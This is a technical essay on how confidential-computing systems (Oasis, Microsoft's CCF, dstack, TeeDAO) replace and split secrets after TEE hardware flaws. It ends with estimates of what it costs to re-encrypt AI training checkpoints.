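Oasis has claimed to be safe from the flaws that affected its competitors, both after ÆPIC Leak and after the memory-bus attacks of 2025. Its defence has always depended partly on choosing its members. After ÆPIC Leak, Oasis said that only trusted operators could join the committees with access to keys, and that nodes had to renew their attestations regularly, so any node that skipped a required update would lose that access.

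The renewal rule gave less protection at the time than it seems to, because verifiers had no new TCB information for the first 87 days after ÆPIC Leak was disclosed. During that period, Oasis was relying on its operators' honesty. It judged that there had never been a significant risk of exposure, which was probably right because the operators were a small, known group. But the network had only one master secret and could not yet replace it, so any leak of that secret would have exposed all past and future state.

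Oasis said it was unaffected in the week when Battering RAM and WireTap became public in 2025. Only one of the several reasons it gave depends on the processor's generation, namely that the key manager and Sapphire run on the original version of SGX, which does not use the deterministic memory encryption that the attacks exploit. Oasis did not say this about Cipher.

This defence stops an operator from reading the secrets out of their own key manager with a probe on the memory bus. However old the honest members' processors are, it does not stop an outsider from forging a quote with a key stolen from a newer server, unless the network also refuses quotes from newer processors.

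The conditions for membership keep out a forger, and they work on any hardware. A new key manager needs approval by a governance vote, and a node that joins Sapphire or Cipher must belong to a validator with at least 5 million ROSE, the network's currency, at stake. The chain enforces these rules, and Oasis argues that nobody can get around them even with stolen attestation keys. That is true for registration, but it is true for the secrets only if key managers also refuse requests from unregistered enclaves, because the signed policy identifies callers only by their enclave identity, which a forger can copy.

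Oasis attributed its immunity to a design from years earlier, but it also said that it had added governance requirements for committee membership after the researchers warned it privately. Part of its protection was therefore a response to the attacks, as it was at Secret Network. Oasis added these requirements before the public disclosure and without an emergency upgrade.

Oasis also has a blacklist of processors that can be updated as new flaws appear, which lets the network exclude machines without waiting for Intel to issue a fix. But the blacklist helps only after someone has identified the flawed processors, and a blacklisted machine keeps any secrets it has already copied.

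Oasis' last reason was that ephemeral keys rotate every epoch and enclaves erase the old ones, so past transactions stay protected even after a compromise. This does not depend on the type of processor, provided that the enclaves also replace their encryption keys. But it covers only transactions, and the statement does not mention contract state. *ADR 0023*, from July of the same year, had acknowledged that one compromised key manager could expose that state. To remove the risk, it proposed splitting secrets among the key managers so that none would hold a whole one.

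Oasis relies on both its membership rules and its old processors to protect the master secret. The rules keep strangers out but do not restrain an approved operator, and the original SGX blocks the one cheap attack that such an operator could carry out at home. The processors' protection will end when Intel stops supporting them. If Oasis then moves its key managers to newer servers with deterministic memory encryption, any single approved operator could use a probe to take every generation of the master secret.

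## Confidential Consortium Framework: a new ledger key after a node is removed

Oasis can replace its master secrets on a timetable. In Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), each node keeps a copy of the same encrypted ledger, and the members of a consortium, such as a group of banks with a joint payment service, vote on when to replace the ledger's key.

An attacker who breaks into one node gets both keys that all nodes share. The ledger key (called the "ledger secret" in CCF) encrypts private transactions, and the identity key proves to users that they have reached the real service. The consortium can replace the ledger key as soon as a vote passes, but replacing the identity key takes far more work.

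### One vote to remove the node, another to change the key

Howard and colleagues describe how a node leaves the group. Russinovich, Ashton and colleagues (2019), in *CCF*, the technical report that introduced the framework, describe how the remaining nodes get a new key. Together the steps are:

1. A member proposes removing the node, and the members vote. Under the default rules, a strict majority of them must approve.
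2. The primary, the node that puts transactions in order, records the node as retiring. Once a majority of the nodes have stored that record, the node no longer belongs to the group. The primary then adds a second record, so that any later primary also knows, and the operator can switch the machine off.
3. A member proposes a ledger re-key, and the members vote again.
4. The primary generates a random key for AES-256-GCM, a cipher that also detects tampering. It encrypts a copy for each remaining node and writes the copies to the ledger.
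5. Once a majority of the nodes have stored this transaction, all of them switch to the new key at the same point in the ledger and use it for every later transaction.

Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations* recommends re-keying "to limit the scope of key compromise" and gives the removal of a node as an example of when to do it. Removing a node does not trigger a re-key, so the members must vote for each separately. If they vote only to remove the node, the removed machine's operator still has the current ledger key and can read new transactions from any copy of the ledger. Copies are easy to find because each node writes the ledger to its host's disk, outside the enclave. If the members re-key before they remove the node, that node receives the new key.

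A consortium can avoid both mistakes by changing its rules. CCF's voting rules and the actions members can propose are defined in a JavaScript program, which the members can replace by vote. They could define one action that removes a node and then re-keys, and test that the removed node gets no copy of the new key. They could also let a single member order a re-key, because an unnecessary re-key does little harm and a majority may be hard to reach at short notice.

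CCF can remove three vulnerable nodes out of five without stopping the service, because it can add and remove any number of nodes in one step. The patched replacements first copy the ledger without receiving the keys. After the members approve them, a majority of the old set of nodes and a majority of the new set must confirm the switch. The vulnerable nodes must therefore keep running until the switch is complete, and the consortium should re-key immediately afterwards.

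In the 2019 design, a retiring node also erases its memory and signs a certificate that it has shut down. Russinovich and colleagues argue that this gives some forward secrecy, because a retired node can no longer leak anything. The argument holds for a sound machine, but not after a flaw such as ÆPIC Leak, because an attacker may have read the keys out of the enclave months before the node retired.

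The primary also encrypts the copies in step 4 differently than it did in 2019. Originally it used temporary keys agreed separately with each node, as extra protection in case an enclave was compromised later. According to Microsoft's current description, it uses the receiving node's RSA public key. The encrypted copies stay in the ledger, so an attacker who steals a remaining node's private RSA key can open the copy from each later re-key as well, until the consortium removes that node too. The TEE.fail researchers used the same weakness to get Secret Network's seed.

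### The newest key opens the whole history

Each time the service re-keys, it encrypts the old ledger key under the new one and writes the result to the ledger. After two re-keys, the ledger contains two such links:

link₁ = Encrypt(key K2, message K1)

link₂ = Encrypt(key K3, message K2)

Anyone with K3 can decrypt link₂ to get K2, then use K2 to decrypt link₁ and get K1. The chain cannot be followed in the other direction. Someone with K1 can also see its encrypted form in link₁, but AES is designed so that knowing both does not reveal the key, K2.

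Suppose a service starts with ledger key K1 in January. In April the consortium removes node A and re-keys to K2, and in August it removes node B and re-keys to K3. An attacker broke into both nodes before their removal and has an up-to-date copy of the ledger.

| Key the attacker has | Entries from January to April | Entries from April to August | Entries since August |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1, from node A | Readable | Unreadable | Unreadable |
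| K2, from node B | Readable | Readable | Unreadable |
| K3, from any current node | Readable | Readable | Readable |

The first two rows show that re-keying gives the ledger post-compromise security, but the third shows that the ledger has no forward secrecy. However many times the consortium re-keys, an attacker who breaks into one current node can read everything since January, including entries from before that node joined. Oasis has the same problem because each new key manager copies every old generation of the master secret, whereas a new CCF node needs only the newest key and the ledger.

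This makes the choice of remaining nodes more important than the number of re-keys. If the consortium removes node A for a processor flaw but keeps another machine with the same processor, an attacker who exploits that machine after the re-key gets K2, and K1 with it.

### Disaster recovery and audit

The chain exists mainly so that the consortium can recover the service if most nodes fail. CCF nodes do not resume from their own disks, because a dishonest host could give them an old version of the ledger. If a majority crash permanently, there may be no group left for a node to rejoin. The consortium then has to rebuild the service from a copy of the ledger, and it needs the ledger key to read the private part.

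The service encrypts the ledger key under a separate wrapping key and splits the wrapping key into n recovery shares. Any k shares are enough to rebuild the wrapping key, and fewer than k reveal nothing about it. The service encrypts each share to a different member of the consortium and writes the encrypted shares to the ledger.

Every re-key produces a new wrapped key and new shares. Members need only their latest shares, which give them the newest ledger key, and the chain lets them recover all the earlier keys from it. The 2019 design did this by encrypting every ledger key so far under each new wrapping key, so each re-key took more work than the last. The current design adds one link each time. Microsoft's *Built-in Maps* explains that the links are in a public table because a node rebuilding the service has to read them before it has any keys.

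Any k recovery members can combine their shares to rebuild the newest key on an ordinary computer, without the trusted hardware, and use it to read a copy of the whole ledger. The consortium can set k as low as 1, which would let any one of them do this alone. By default, k is the initial number of members. This protects best against collusion, but losing one share then makes recovery impossible.

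A member's departure also calls for a re-key. CCF issues new shares when a member with a recovery share leaves, but according to Microsoft's *ccf::ShareManager Class Reference*, the new shares protect the same ledger key. The old shares and the old wrapped key remain in the ledger. If the recovery threshold k is 2 and two of five members leave together, they can still combine their old shares and read transactions made after they left. They lose access to new transactions only when the remaining members re-key.

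Auditing is another reason to keep old entries readable. A CCF application can query the ledger's history, for example to produce a bank statement or to show a regulator the accounts above some threshold. If the nodes deleted K1, these queries would fail for entries written before April.

Russinovich and colleagues proposed a way to delete old keys. The nodes would save a checkpoint, a copy of the service's current data, and then erase the ledger keys from before it. In a payment service, an attacker who later stole a node's key would learn each account's balance but not the payments that led to it. Russinovich and colleagues claimed forward secrecy only for data that the application had since deleted or overwritten. Even this protection would fail if the service kept encrypting the old keys for its members, as the framework's own recovery scheme did.

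The chain has the same effect today, because erasing K1 from the nodes leaves an encrypted copy in the ledger. A consortium that wanted forward secrecy would have to change the framework to stop writing the links and accept that recovery and audit could reach back only to the last checkpoint.

### What a re-key costs

A re-key costs the same for a ledger of one gigabyte as for one of ten terabytes, because the service does not re-encrypt any old entries. For a service with five nodes and three recovery members, the primary writes about ten short items:

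- five copies of the new key, one for each node;
- the new key under the new wrapping key;
- three recovery shares;
- one link to the previous key.

Together they take up a few kilobytes. The storage and computation needed grow with the number of nodes and members, and reading the oldest entries takes one more short decryption for each re-key since they were written. A consortium could re-key every day for years without noticeable overhead.

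Re-encrypting the old entries would also stop users from verifying them, which is the ledger's main purpose. Nodes arrange hashes of the transactions in a tree and sign its root, and users get receipts that let them check a transaction against a signed root. *CCF Profile for COSE Receipts* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), a draft IETF standard, specifies that each transaction's leaf in the tree includes a hash of the complete ledger entry. If the nodes re-encrypted an entry, its hash would change, the tree would no longer match the signed root, and users' existing receipts would stop working. An operator can still delete a copy of the old ledger.

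### The identity key that removed nodes also hold

A re-key does not replace the service's identity key. Howard and colleagues list only two occasions when a service generates one: when it first starts and when it restarts after a disaster. The service can renew its certificate, but Microsoft notes that this changes the validity dates, not the key. An attacker who copied the identity key from node A in March can therefore still use it after any number of re-keys.

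With the identity key, the attacker can set up a fake service that presents a valid certificate. Users who check only the certificate would send it their private data, which the attacker would receive before it reached the ledger. The attacker would have to redirect users' connections, which a machine's operator or hosting company may be able to do. The attacker could also sign receipts for transactions that never took place. Users have some chance of noticing these attacks because they require contact with users, whereas reading a ledger with a stolen key does not.

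Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that compromising the hardware may let an attacker produce invalid and divergent versions of the ledger. They suggest that users regularly audit the ledger's consistency, fetch the nodes' attestations and confirm that the nodes run up-to-date platform components. These checks help users who carry them out but do not invalidate the stolen key.

To replace the key, the consortium has to go through the disaster-recovery procedure on purpose:

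1. The operators stop the old service, copy its ledger and start new nodes from the copy. The new nodes generate a new identity key and a new ledger key, and restore the public part of the ledger.
2. The members vote to open the new service. Their proposal names both the old identity and the new one, which ties the vote to one particular recovery.
3. At least k members submit their recovery shares, and the nodes decrypt the private part. The service cannot process new transactions in the meantime.
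4. The operators send the new certificate to every user, and the users stop accepting the old one.

Microsoft's *Disaster Recovery* calls the procedure costly and recommends it only when operators are confident that the service will not heal by itself. Using it after a hardware compromise would go beyond that advice, but a consortium would have good reason to do so if an attacker might have held a node's keys, because the attacker could otherwise keep a working copy of the service's identity indefinitely. The recovery can wait for a planned maintenance period, but the consortium should re-key the ledger without waiting.

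Birkholz and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator could exploit this procedure by starting the new service from a shortened ledger, which would erase recent transactions. Users can detect this by checking that the transactions in their latest receipts appear in the new ledger. Before a planned restart, the consortium can also stop accepting transactions and wait until all the nodes have identical copies of the ledger.

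The new service can endorse the previous identity so that receipts from before the change stay valid. But the attacker can still sign with the old key, and may produce a receipt that appears to date from before the change. Anyone relying on an old receipt after such an incident should therefore verify its signature and also check it against the ledger.

### Azure's managed version

Microsoft also offered CCF as a hosted service, Azure Managed CCF. In announcing the preview, Microsoft said the service would handle code upgrades and disaster recovery while customers formed consortia and voted on proposals. Microsoft is now deprecating it, with no further updates or support, and recommends moving to Azure confidential ledger. That service also runs on CCF and protects private data with the same combination of ledger keys, wrapping key and recovery shares, according to Microsoft's *Azure confidential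 ledger FAQ*.

The open-source framework remains under development, and consortia can still run it themselves. Microsoft's *Releases* lists version 7.0.0 on 21 April 2026. By then Microsoft had dropped support for SGX, on which it first built CCF, leaving AMD's SEV-SNP. The FAQ for Azure confidential ledger still lists SGX as the service's hardware, so either the service runs an older version or the FAQ is out of date. A consortium on the current version cannot use Intel's status values to decide which nodes to remove, and has to set its own minimum versions for AMD's firmware.

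## Splitting the secret among nodes: dstack and TeeDAO

Every CCF node holds the whole ledger key, so an attacker needs to break only one machine to get it. Threshold secret sharing, which CCF uses for its members' recovery shares, can also split a secret among the machines, so that an attacker has to break several.

### A small example

Adi Shamir's scheme of 1979, which most systems use, hides the secret in a random curve. In the simplest case the curve is a straight line, and any two shares are enough. Suppose three nodes are to share the secret 7. They do all arithmetic modulo 17, which means they keep only the remainder after dividing by 17. A dealer picks a random slope, here 4, and gives node x the value

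f(x) = 7 + 4x (mod 17)

Node 1 receives 11, node 2 receives 15 and node 3 receives 2, the remainder of 19. The secret is f(0). Two points fix a line, so nodes 1 and 2 can work back to it:

f(0) = 2 × f(1) − f(2) = 22 − 15 = 7

An attacker who has only the share 11 learns nothing about the secret, because each of the 17 possible secrets fits that share with a different slope. Real systems use a much larger prime than 17, which makes guessing the secret impractical.

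The dealer can require more shares by using a curve of higher degree. A curve of degree t takes t + 1 points to fix, so with t = 2 and five nodes, any three can rebuild the secret even if the other two are lost. If each machine again has an independent 1 per cent risk of compromise in a year, the chance that five machines leak the secret falls from about 5 per cent with full copies to about 1 in 100,000. This improvement depends almost entirely on the compromises being independent.

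The dealer is a weak point because it knows the secret. Nodes can do without one if each deals out shares of its own random number and adds up the shares it receives. This gives each node a share of the secret, which is the sum of all the random numbers and which no node has seen. NEAR, a blockchain that splits a signing key among independent operators, generates the key in a distributed way, so the full key never exists on any machine. Some operators run their nodes inside TDX, and existing operators vote on adding or removing an operator.

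### Making stolen shares useless

A patient attacker could steal one share this year and another next year. To prevent this, the nodes refresh their shares from time to time by adding a fresh sharing of zero. In the example, they might use the line g(x) = 9x (mod 17), which passes through zero:

| Node | Old share | Share of zero | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 15 | 1 | 16 |
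| 3 | 2 | 10 | 12 |

Every share has changed, but the secret is still 7. Nodes 1 and 2 now compute 2 × 3 − 16 = −10, which is 7 modulo 17. An attacker who combines node 1's old share with node 2's new one gets 2 × 11 − 16 = 6, which is wrong and does not help narrow down the secret.

No single node may choose the slope 9, because an attacker on that node could use it to update stolen shares. Each node therefore deals its own random sharing of zero, and all the nodes add them together. They must also delete their old shares, because two from the same period still give 7, however many refreshes have happened since. Shares that enclaves have sealed to disk may survive in backups. An attacker who collects enough backups from one period, and can break the processors that sealed them, gets the secret.

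Replacing nodes is harder than refreshing shares. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) gives an example with five nodes, any three of which can rebuild the secret. Nodes A2 and A3 leave and hand their shares to newcomers B2 and B3. The attacker controls only two nodes in each committee, A1 and A2 before the change and B2 and B3 after it. Because B3 received A3's share, the attacker now has the shares of A1, A2 and A3 and can rebuild the secret.

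CHURP, a protocol from the blockchain research initiative IC3, solves this by raising the threshold during the handover. It hides the secret in a polynomial with two variables, B(x, y), as B(0, 0). With t = 2, the polynomial has degree 2 in x and degree 4 in y. The handover has three steps:

1. Each member of the new committee collects points from the old one and computes a share along the other variable. Rebuilding the secret from these temporary shares takes five of them, and an attacker with two old nodes and two new ones has at most four.
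2. The new members add a sharing of zero.
3. They switch back to ordinary shares, of which three are enough, and the old committee deletes its own.

For a committee of 100 nodes, this takes about 2 MB of network traffic if every node follows the protocol, compared with 5 GB for the best earlier method, according to Hacking Distributed. If a node cheats, the others detect it and switch to a slower version.

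Oasis chose CHURP in its 2025 proposal for splitting the key managers' secrets. An enclave that needs a key would ask more than t key managers for shares of that one key and assemble it locally. A compromised compute enclave would still expose the keys it had assembled. The proposal is still marked "Proposed". Version 0.2403.0 of Oasis's software already included transactions for joining a CHURP committee, but this does not show that the main network relies on CHURP.

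### dstack: a design with shares and a service without them

Phala's dstack kit needs a key service because its containers must move between machines, which sealing would prevent. In *Dstack*, Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025) describe a service that holds one root key and derives every application's keys from it, including those for disk encryption. Their design assumes that attackers can break TEEs. They published it on 23 September 2025, a week before the disclosure of WireTap.

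Zhou and colleagues describe two ways to hold the root key. Under simple duplication, the first node generates the key and gives a copy to each further node that passes attestation. The key survives as long as one node does, but one compromised node reveals it. The alternative uses Shamir's scheme to split the key among the nodes, which then derive application keys jointly. They write that the service relies on the TEE only to measure the program, and not for the security of key management. This can be true only when the key is split, because under duplication every node holds the whole root key in memory, protected only by the TEE.

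The service can change keys at three levels. An earlier draft by Zhou and Yin, *Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, gives the formula for a sealing key, in which KDF is a key derivation function:

SealingKey(epoch) = KDF(RootKey, (deployer, application hash, nonce, "seal", epoch))

Raising the epoch number gives an application a new key without changing the root key. A worker under suspicion does not receive the new key. However, anyone who has the root key can compute the sealing keys for all epochs, past and future.

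| Change | What applications have to do | Attacker it locks out of new data |
|---|---|---|
| New shares of the same root key | Nothing | One with too few shares to rebuild the root key |
| New epoch in the derivation | Start using a new key, and re-encrypt old data | One with an application's key but not the root key |
| New root key | Re-encrypt all data during a transition window | One with the root key |

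Changing the shares does not disrupt applications, because their own keys stay the same. For the same reason, it does not help if an application key has already leaked. Replacing the root key changes every key in the system, so Zhou and colleagues propose a period in which both root keys are valid. Applications re-encrypt their data during this period, and the service then permanently destroys the old key. An application that is offline for the whole period would lose its data, so the operators have reason to make the period long. But until the period ends, a thief with the old root key can read any data that applications have not yet re-encrypted.

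Zhou and colleagues say they have developed both versions, but Phala's own documentation describes only a service without shares. Phala's *Threat Model and Security Guarantees* calls the root key "currently a single point of trust" inside the key service's TEE. Both that document and Phala's *Glossary* describe multi-party computation, in which nodes compute jointly on shares, as planned. According to *Early Thoughts on Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, the company's older SGX network also had no multi-party computation yet, and someone had to trigger key rotation by hand in a catastrophe.

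Phala's *KMS and Key Delivery* describes rotating keys by changing the derivation inputs, which would not help if the root key had leaked. A dstack user should therefore assume that breaking the key service exposes the keys of every application that depends on it.

Eviction is also slow. To stop the service from giving keys to a piece of software, the administrators have to withdraw its measurement from a blockchain contract. Phala's *Governance Operations* requires several signatures and then a waiting period, typically 24 to 72 hours in production, which nobody can skip in an emergency. The delay gives users time to notice an illegitimate change, but in an incident it also lets an attacker keep receiving keys for up to three more days. By comparison, SCRT Labs stopped registrations on Secret Network within a day.

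Withdrawing a measurement also doesn't help with a processor flaw, because patched and unpatched machines run the same software. Applications can instead upgrade their contracts to require the status UpToDate, an option that Phala announced along with other stricter checks. The upgrade goes through the same waiting period, so it is worth doing before the next disclosure.

### TeeDAO: one vote for removal and resharing

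In CCF, removing a node and changing the key require separate votes. TeeDAO, a research prototype that Xu and colleagues published in June 2026, needs only one vote to remove a node and reshare the secrets. A single agreed configuration determines which nodes vote, which hold shares and which take part in computations. Changing the membership automatically starts a resharing.

The committee has n = 3t + 1 nodes on TEEs of different types, and any t + 1 shares rebuild a secret. Each member has one of three statuses:

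- **Trusted**: the node has given fresh attestation evidence that it runs the approved code on a platform version the vendor has not revoked.
- **Revoked**: the evidence shows unapproved code or a vulnerable platform version.
- **Expired**: the node can't provide fresh evidence that others can verify, for example because the vendor's security data is missing or stale.

The Expired status limits what a host gains by withholding new vendor data from its enclave. An enclave that cannot refresh a member's status within a set time marks that member as Expired, and the committee's rules can then quarantine the node.

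After a vendor discloses a flaw, a removal goes like this:

1. The enclaves regularly download the vendor's data and check its signature.
2. An enclave that finds a member's platform on the new list sends the evidence to the leader, the node that currently proposes decisions.
3. The leader proposes removing the member and attaches the evidence.
4. Each node checks the evidence itself and votes. The proposal passes with 2t + 1 votes.
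5. The vote installs the new configuration, and the service pauses. The remaining members create new shares of the same secrets, and clients that send requests in the meantime get a message to try again.
6. When the resharing is complete, the service resumes.

Members can also accuse a node of breaking the protocol, but they must submit its signed messages as proof. If the evidence fails the check, the accuser becomes a suspect too. A dishonest leader cannot admit a node on its own, because the other members verify the newcomer's attestation. If the attestation fails, they reject the proposal and replace the leader.

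A removed machine can apply to rejoin after its owner has patched it. It no longer has a valid share, so the other members send it contributions from which its enclave computes a new one, without anyone assembling the secret.

TeeDAO also signs each result together with the configuration and its position in the log. If a vendor later reports a flaw, auditors can find the results that a committee produced while the affected node was a member.

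### Speed of the prototype

Xu and colleagues ran TeeDAO on Intel SGX, Intel TDX and CSV, a TEE from the chipmaker Hygon that protects virtual machines. They compared it with COBRA, an earlier system that ran on ordinary servers and whose resharing method TeeDAO reuses. With 61 nodes, TeeDAO on TDX handled 1.8 times as many write requests as COBRA, and on SGX 1.6 times as many. The gain comes mainly from HotStuff, a faster voting protocol, not the TEEs. HotStuff without secret sharing was about five times as fast as TeeDAO on TDX.

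The time needed to change the membership matters more after a flaw is disclosed. The table gives the seconds needed to remove a node and reshare 1,000 stored secrets, and the seconds needed to bring a node back. Each time is the sum of the two phases that the paper reports.

| Nodes | Remove: TDX | Remove: SGX | Remove: COBRA | Bring back: TDX | Bring back: SGX | Bring back: COBRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
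| 4 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 11.6 | 18.6 | 12.7 | 5.0 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| 31 | 36.2 | 49.7 | 32.1 | 15.7 | 17.5 | 13.0 |

TeeDAO can add or remove nodes quickly in small committees, but it loses its advantage over COBRA as committees grow. Removing a node on TDX takes fifteen times as long with 31 nodes as with 4. On Hygon's CSV, removal took 4.1 seconds with 4 nodes and 40.3 seconds with 25. A mixed committee of seven nodes took 5.5 seconds to remove a node and 2.6 seconds to bring one back.

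All of these figures come from machines with a round trip of less than 0.1 milliseconds between them, as in a single data centre. A committee spread across companies in different cities would need longer, because the protocol involves several rounds of messages. Even a few minutes would be negligible next to the time Secret Network took to eject its vulnerable nodes.

TeeDAO can also compute on shares without assembling the secret. Compared with ordinary multi-party computation, Xu and colleagues report an overhead below 10 per cent for most tasks and below 18 per cent for the slowest, a logistic regression. TEEs therefore add little overhead to multi-party computation, but multi-party computation is already slow because each multiplication requires messages between the nodes. The results do not measure how much slower TeeDAO is than ordinary computation inside one enclave.

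### Three assumptions

TeeDAO's guarantees hold only if an attacker never controls more than t of the 3t + 1 nodes at once, if flaws in different types of TEE are unrelated, and if vendors eventually disclose flaws.

In the mixed committees that Xu and colleagues tested, a flaw affecting every TDX machine would let an attacker compromise more than t nodes. Their four-node committee had one SGX node, one CSV node and two TDX nodes. With t = 1, the two TDX shares are enough to rebuild every secret. Their seven-node committee had three TDX nodes and t = 2, so the flaw would give the attacker exactly the three shares needed.

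If no type may have more than t nodes, three types can supply at most 3t nodes, one short of a full committee. A committee therefore needs at least four types, but the prototype supports only three. Adding AMD's SEV-SNP would be enough. A committee of seven could then have two nodes of each of three types and one of the fourth.

A flaw that affects many nodes also makes it difficult to vote them out. In the seven-node committee, a proposal needs five votes, but only four nodes do not run on TDX, so at least one TDX node would have to vote for the removal. If the operators switched off all three TDX nodes, the committee could not decide anything. Removing the three would leave four nodes, which can tolerate only one further compromise. As with CCF, it is sensible to admit replacements in the same change.

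Different designs tend to have different software flaws. ÆPIC Leak, for instance, affected SGX on certain Intel processors but no AMD machines. But SGX and TDX are not independent, because Intel's SGX enclaves sign the quotes for both. An attacker with a stolen Intel certification key could forge a quote for either type, and five of the seven nodes in the tested committee were Intel machines. The memory-bus attacks of 2025 worked against SGX, TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP with similar equipment.

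An attacker with a probe still needs access to t + 1 machines, so the committee should also limit how many nodes one operator runs or one data centre hosts, whereas TeeDAO's rule counts only TEE types. Signal's key-recovery service splits users' secrets among SGX, SEV-SNP and Nitro enclaves that run on several cloud providers.

The vendors' data triggers the removal, so a delay like the one after ÆPIC Leak would also slow the committee. Since the vendors do not patch memory-bus attacks, a probed node would remain Trusted indefinitely. Zhou and colleagues also treat detecting broken TEEs as largely outside dstack's scope. They mention decoy applications with known secrets, and running the same computation on several machines to compare the results. The comparison can catch a node that gives false answers, but not one that leaks secrets while answering correctly.

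Periodic refreshes help even if no one notices the attack. If the committee refreshes its shares every day, an attacker has to control t + 1 nodes within the same day to recover the secret. Refreshes do not protect against an attacker who keeps control of that many nodes, or who uses one flaw to compromise them all within a day.

### When resharing is not enough

Resharing leaves the secret unchanged, so it cannot help once an attacker has t + 1 shares from one period, or the assembled secret. The group then has to replace the secret and re-encrypt the data, as a group with full copies does. After a removal, TeeDAO automatically reshares the secret but does not replace it, so someone has to decide whether resharing is enough.

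The group can decide whether resharing is enough by counting the nodes that were vulnerable to the flaw between two refreshes. If there were more than t, it should treat the secret as leaked, even if there is no sign of an attack. In TeeDAO's seven-node committee, a flaw confined to SGX affects two nodes, so resharing is enough if no other node was compromised in the same period. A TDX flaw affects three nodes, so the group should also replace the secrets.

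The count leaves out places where the secret exists in one piece. A client that reads a value from TeeDAO collects t + 1 shares and rebuilds the value on its own machine, so a flaw in that machine exposes the value even if every committee node is secure. Decryption with an assembled key has the same weakness. Signing avoids it, because each node can produce part of a signature from its share and the leader can combine the parts without the key.

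Sharing also suits Oasis, with its separate key managers, better than Secret Network, where every node has to decrypt the same transactions.

The other limit is the size of the data. Each share in Shamir's scheme is as long as the secret, so seven nodes would store a one-terabyte file as seven terabytes of shares and process all of it at each refresh. In the test of the mixed committee, resharing 1,000 entries took 5.5 seconds. If each entry was a kilobyte, like the requests in the throughput tests, the entries totaled about a megabyte, and resharing a terabyte at that rate would take about two months.

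Shares of a 32-byte master key take up almost no space, so groups with a lot of data can use envelope encryption and split only the master key. The committee can refresh its shares as often as needed without changing any files. But a machine that reads the files still needs their data keys in memory, and resharing the master key does not change those keys.

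## A training cluster: what it costs to re-key model weights and checkpoints

Replacing data keys requires rewriting the files they protect, and a cluster that trains a large AI model accumulates petabytes of them. The cluster's servers, usually with eight GPUs each, work together on one model, which consists of billions or trillions of numbers called parameters or weights. At regular intervals the cluster saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights and the optimizer state, the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter. After a crash, it resumes from the latest checkpoint.

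Suppose the servers run inside enclaves, envelope encryption protects the files, and a hardware flaw forces the operator to replace the keys. The costs below are for a model with one trillion parameters, estimated from published measurements where these exist and stated assumptions elsewhere.

### How much data there is

At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights take up 2 TB. A full checkpoint stores a 4-byte weight and two 4-byte optimizer values for each parameter, for a total of 12 TB. One hundred checkpoints take up 1.2 PB.

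One trillion parameters is a realistic size. The models in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* collection have that many, and the Chinese company's next generation, described in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, has 2.8 trillion. *A.X K2*, part of a South Korean government project, has 688 billion, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). At the same number of bytes per parameter, training them would produce:

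| Model | Parameters | Weights | Full checkpoint | 100 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 1.4 TB | 8.3 TB | 0.8 PB |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 12 TB | 1.2 PB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 33.6 TB | 3.4 PB |

Finished models can be much smaller than checkpoints. The released Kimi K3 weights take up 1.56 TB, a little over half a byte per parameter (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Most of the work comes from the checkpoints, so an operator that protects only a finished, compressed model has little to re-encrypt.

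The estimate of 12 bytes per parameter is close to what one real cluster wrote. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) analysed a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs that trained a model with 102 billion parameters. Each checkpoint was 1,295 GB, or 12.7 bytes per parameter. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, simulates a one-trillion-parameter model with a 15 TB checkpoint, including 13.2 TB of optimizer state. OpenSFS (2026), an organisation for users of the Lustre file system, lists the same test at 18 TB, so the example could be 50% larger.

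The number of checkpoints is harder to predict. Lablup counted 523 saves in 55 days, during which the cluster's storage use grew by about 510 TB, mostly because of checkpoints. That growth is equal to the size of about 390 checkpoints. An operator that kept that many checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model would have 4.7 PB to re-encrypt, and the re-encryption times below would be four times as long.

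### Re-wrapping the data keys

Suppose the operator divides the checkpoints into 1 GB chunks and gives each its own 32-byte data key, making 1.2 million keys. AES-GCM, the usual cipher, adds a 12-byte nonce (a number that must not repeat under the same key) and a 16-byte tag that reveals tampering, so each wrapped key takes 60 bytes. Re-wrapping them all means reading and writing 72 MB.

*Improving Speed and Security in Updatable Encryption Schemes* (Boneh, Eskandarian and colleagues) reports that generating a re-encryption token takes 10 microseconds in one of the schemes tested, because it needs only a few AES-GCM operations on a short header. At that speed, one processor core can generate tokens for 1.2 million keys in about 12 seconds.

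Storage is also fast enough. *PRISM* (2026) describes a storage system that handles over a million small operations a second for a research cluster of about 8,000 GPUs. Re-keying is slow when the master key is in a remote service, because each data key needs one call to unwrap it and another to wrap it again. At an assumed 1,000 calls a second, this takes 40 minutes.

Oxide's *Has anybody seen my keys?* describes a real system that re-wraps keys whenever its membership changes. The servers in an Oxide rack hold Shamir shares of a common secret, and each drive has its own key derived from that secret. When a server joins or leaves, the rack gets a new secret and the remaining servers change the drive keys. The file system changes the keys without re-encrypting the drives' contents.

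Timing is the difficult part. The servers don't all learn at the same moment that a change is final, and each needs both the old and the new secret to change its drive keys. Oxide solves this as follows:

1. One server, the dealer, generates the new secret and splits it into shares. It also encrypts the old secret under a key that it derives from the new one.
2. Each member stores its share and the encrypted old secret.
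3. When a member learns that the change is final, it collects enough shares to rebuild the new secret. It uses this to decrypt the old secret and then changes its drive keys.
4. The member deletes the encrypted old secret.

If the change never becomes final, no member hands out shares of the new secret, and the drives keep their old keys. A training cluster whose servers re-wrap their own files would need a similar procedure. Without one, a server that restarted halfway through could be unable to open some of its files.

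Re-wrapping is not enough if an attacker may have copied the data keys, and the operator then has to rewrite the files.

### Re-encrypting every file

Re-encrypting 1.2 PB takes 20 minutes if the storage can read and write at 1 TB/s at the same time, and 3 hours 20 minutes at 100 GB/s. Published speeds range from about 40 GB/s to nearly 1 TB/s.

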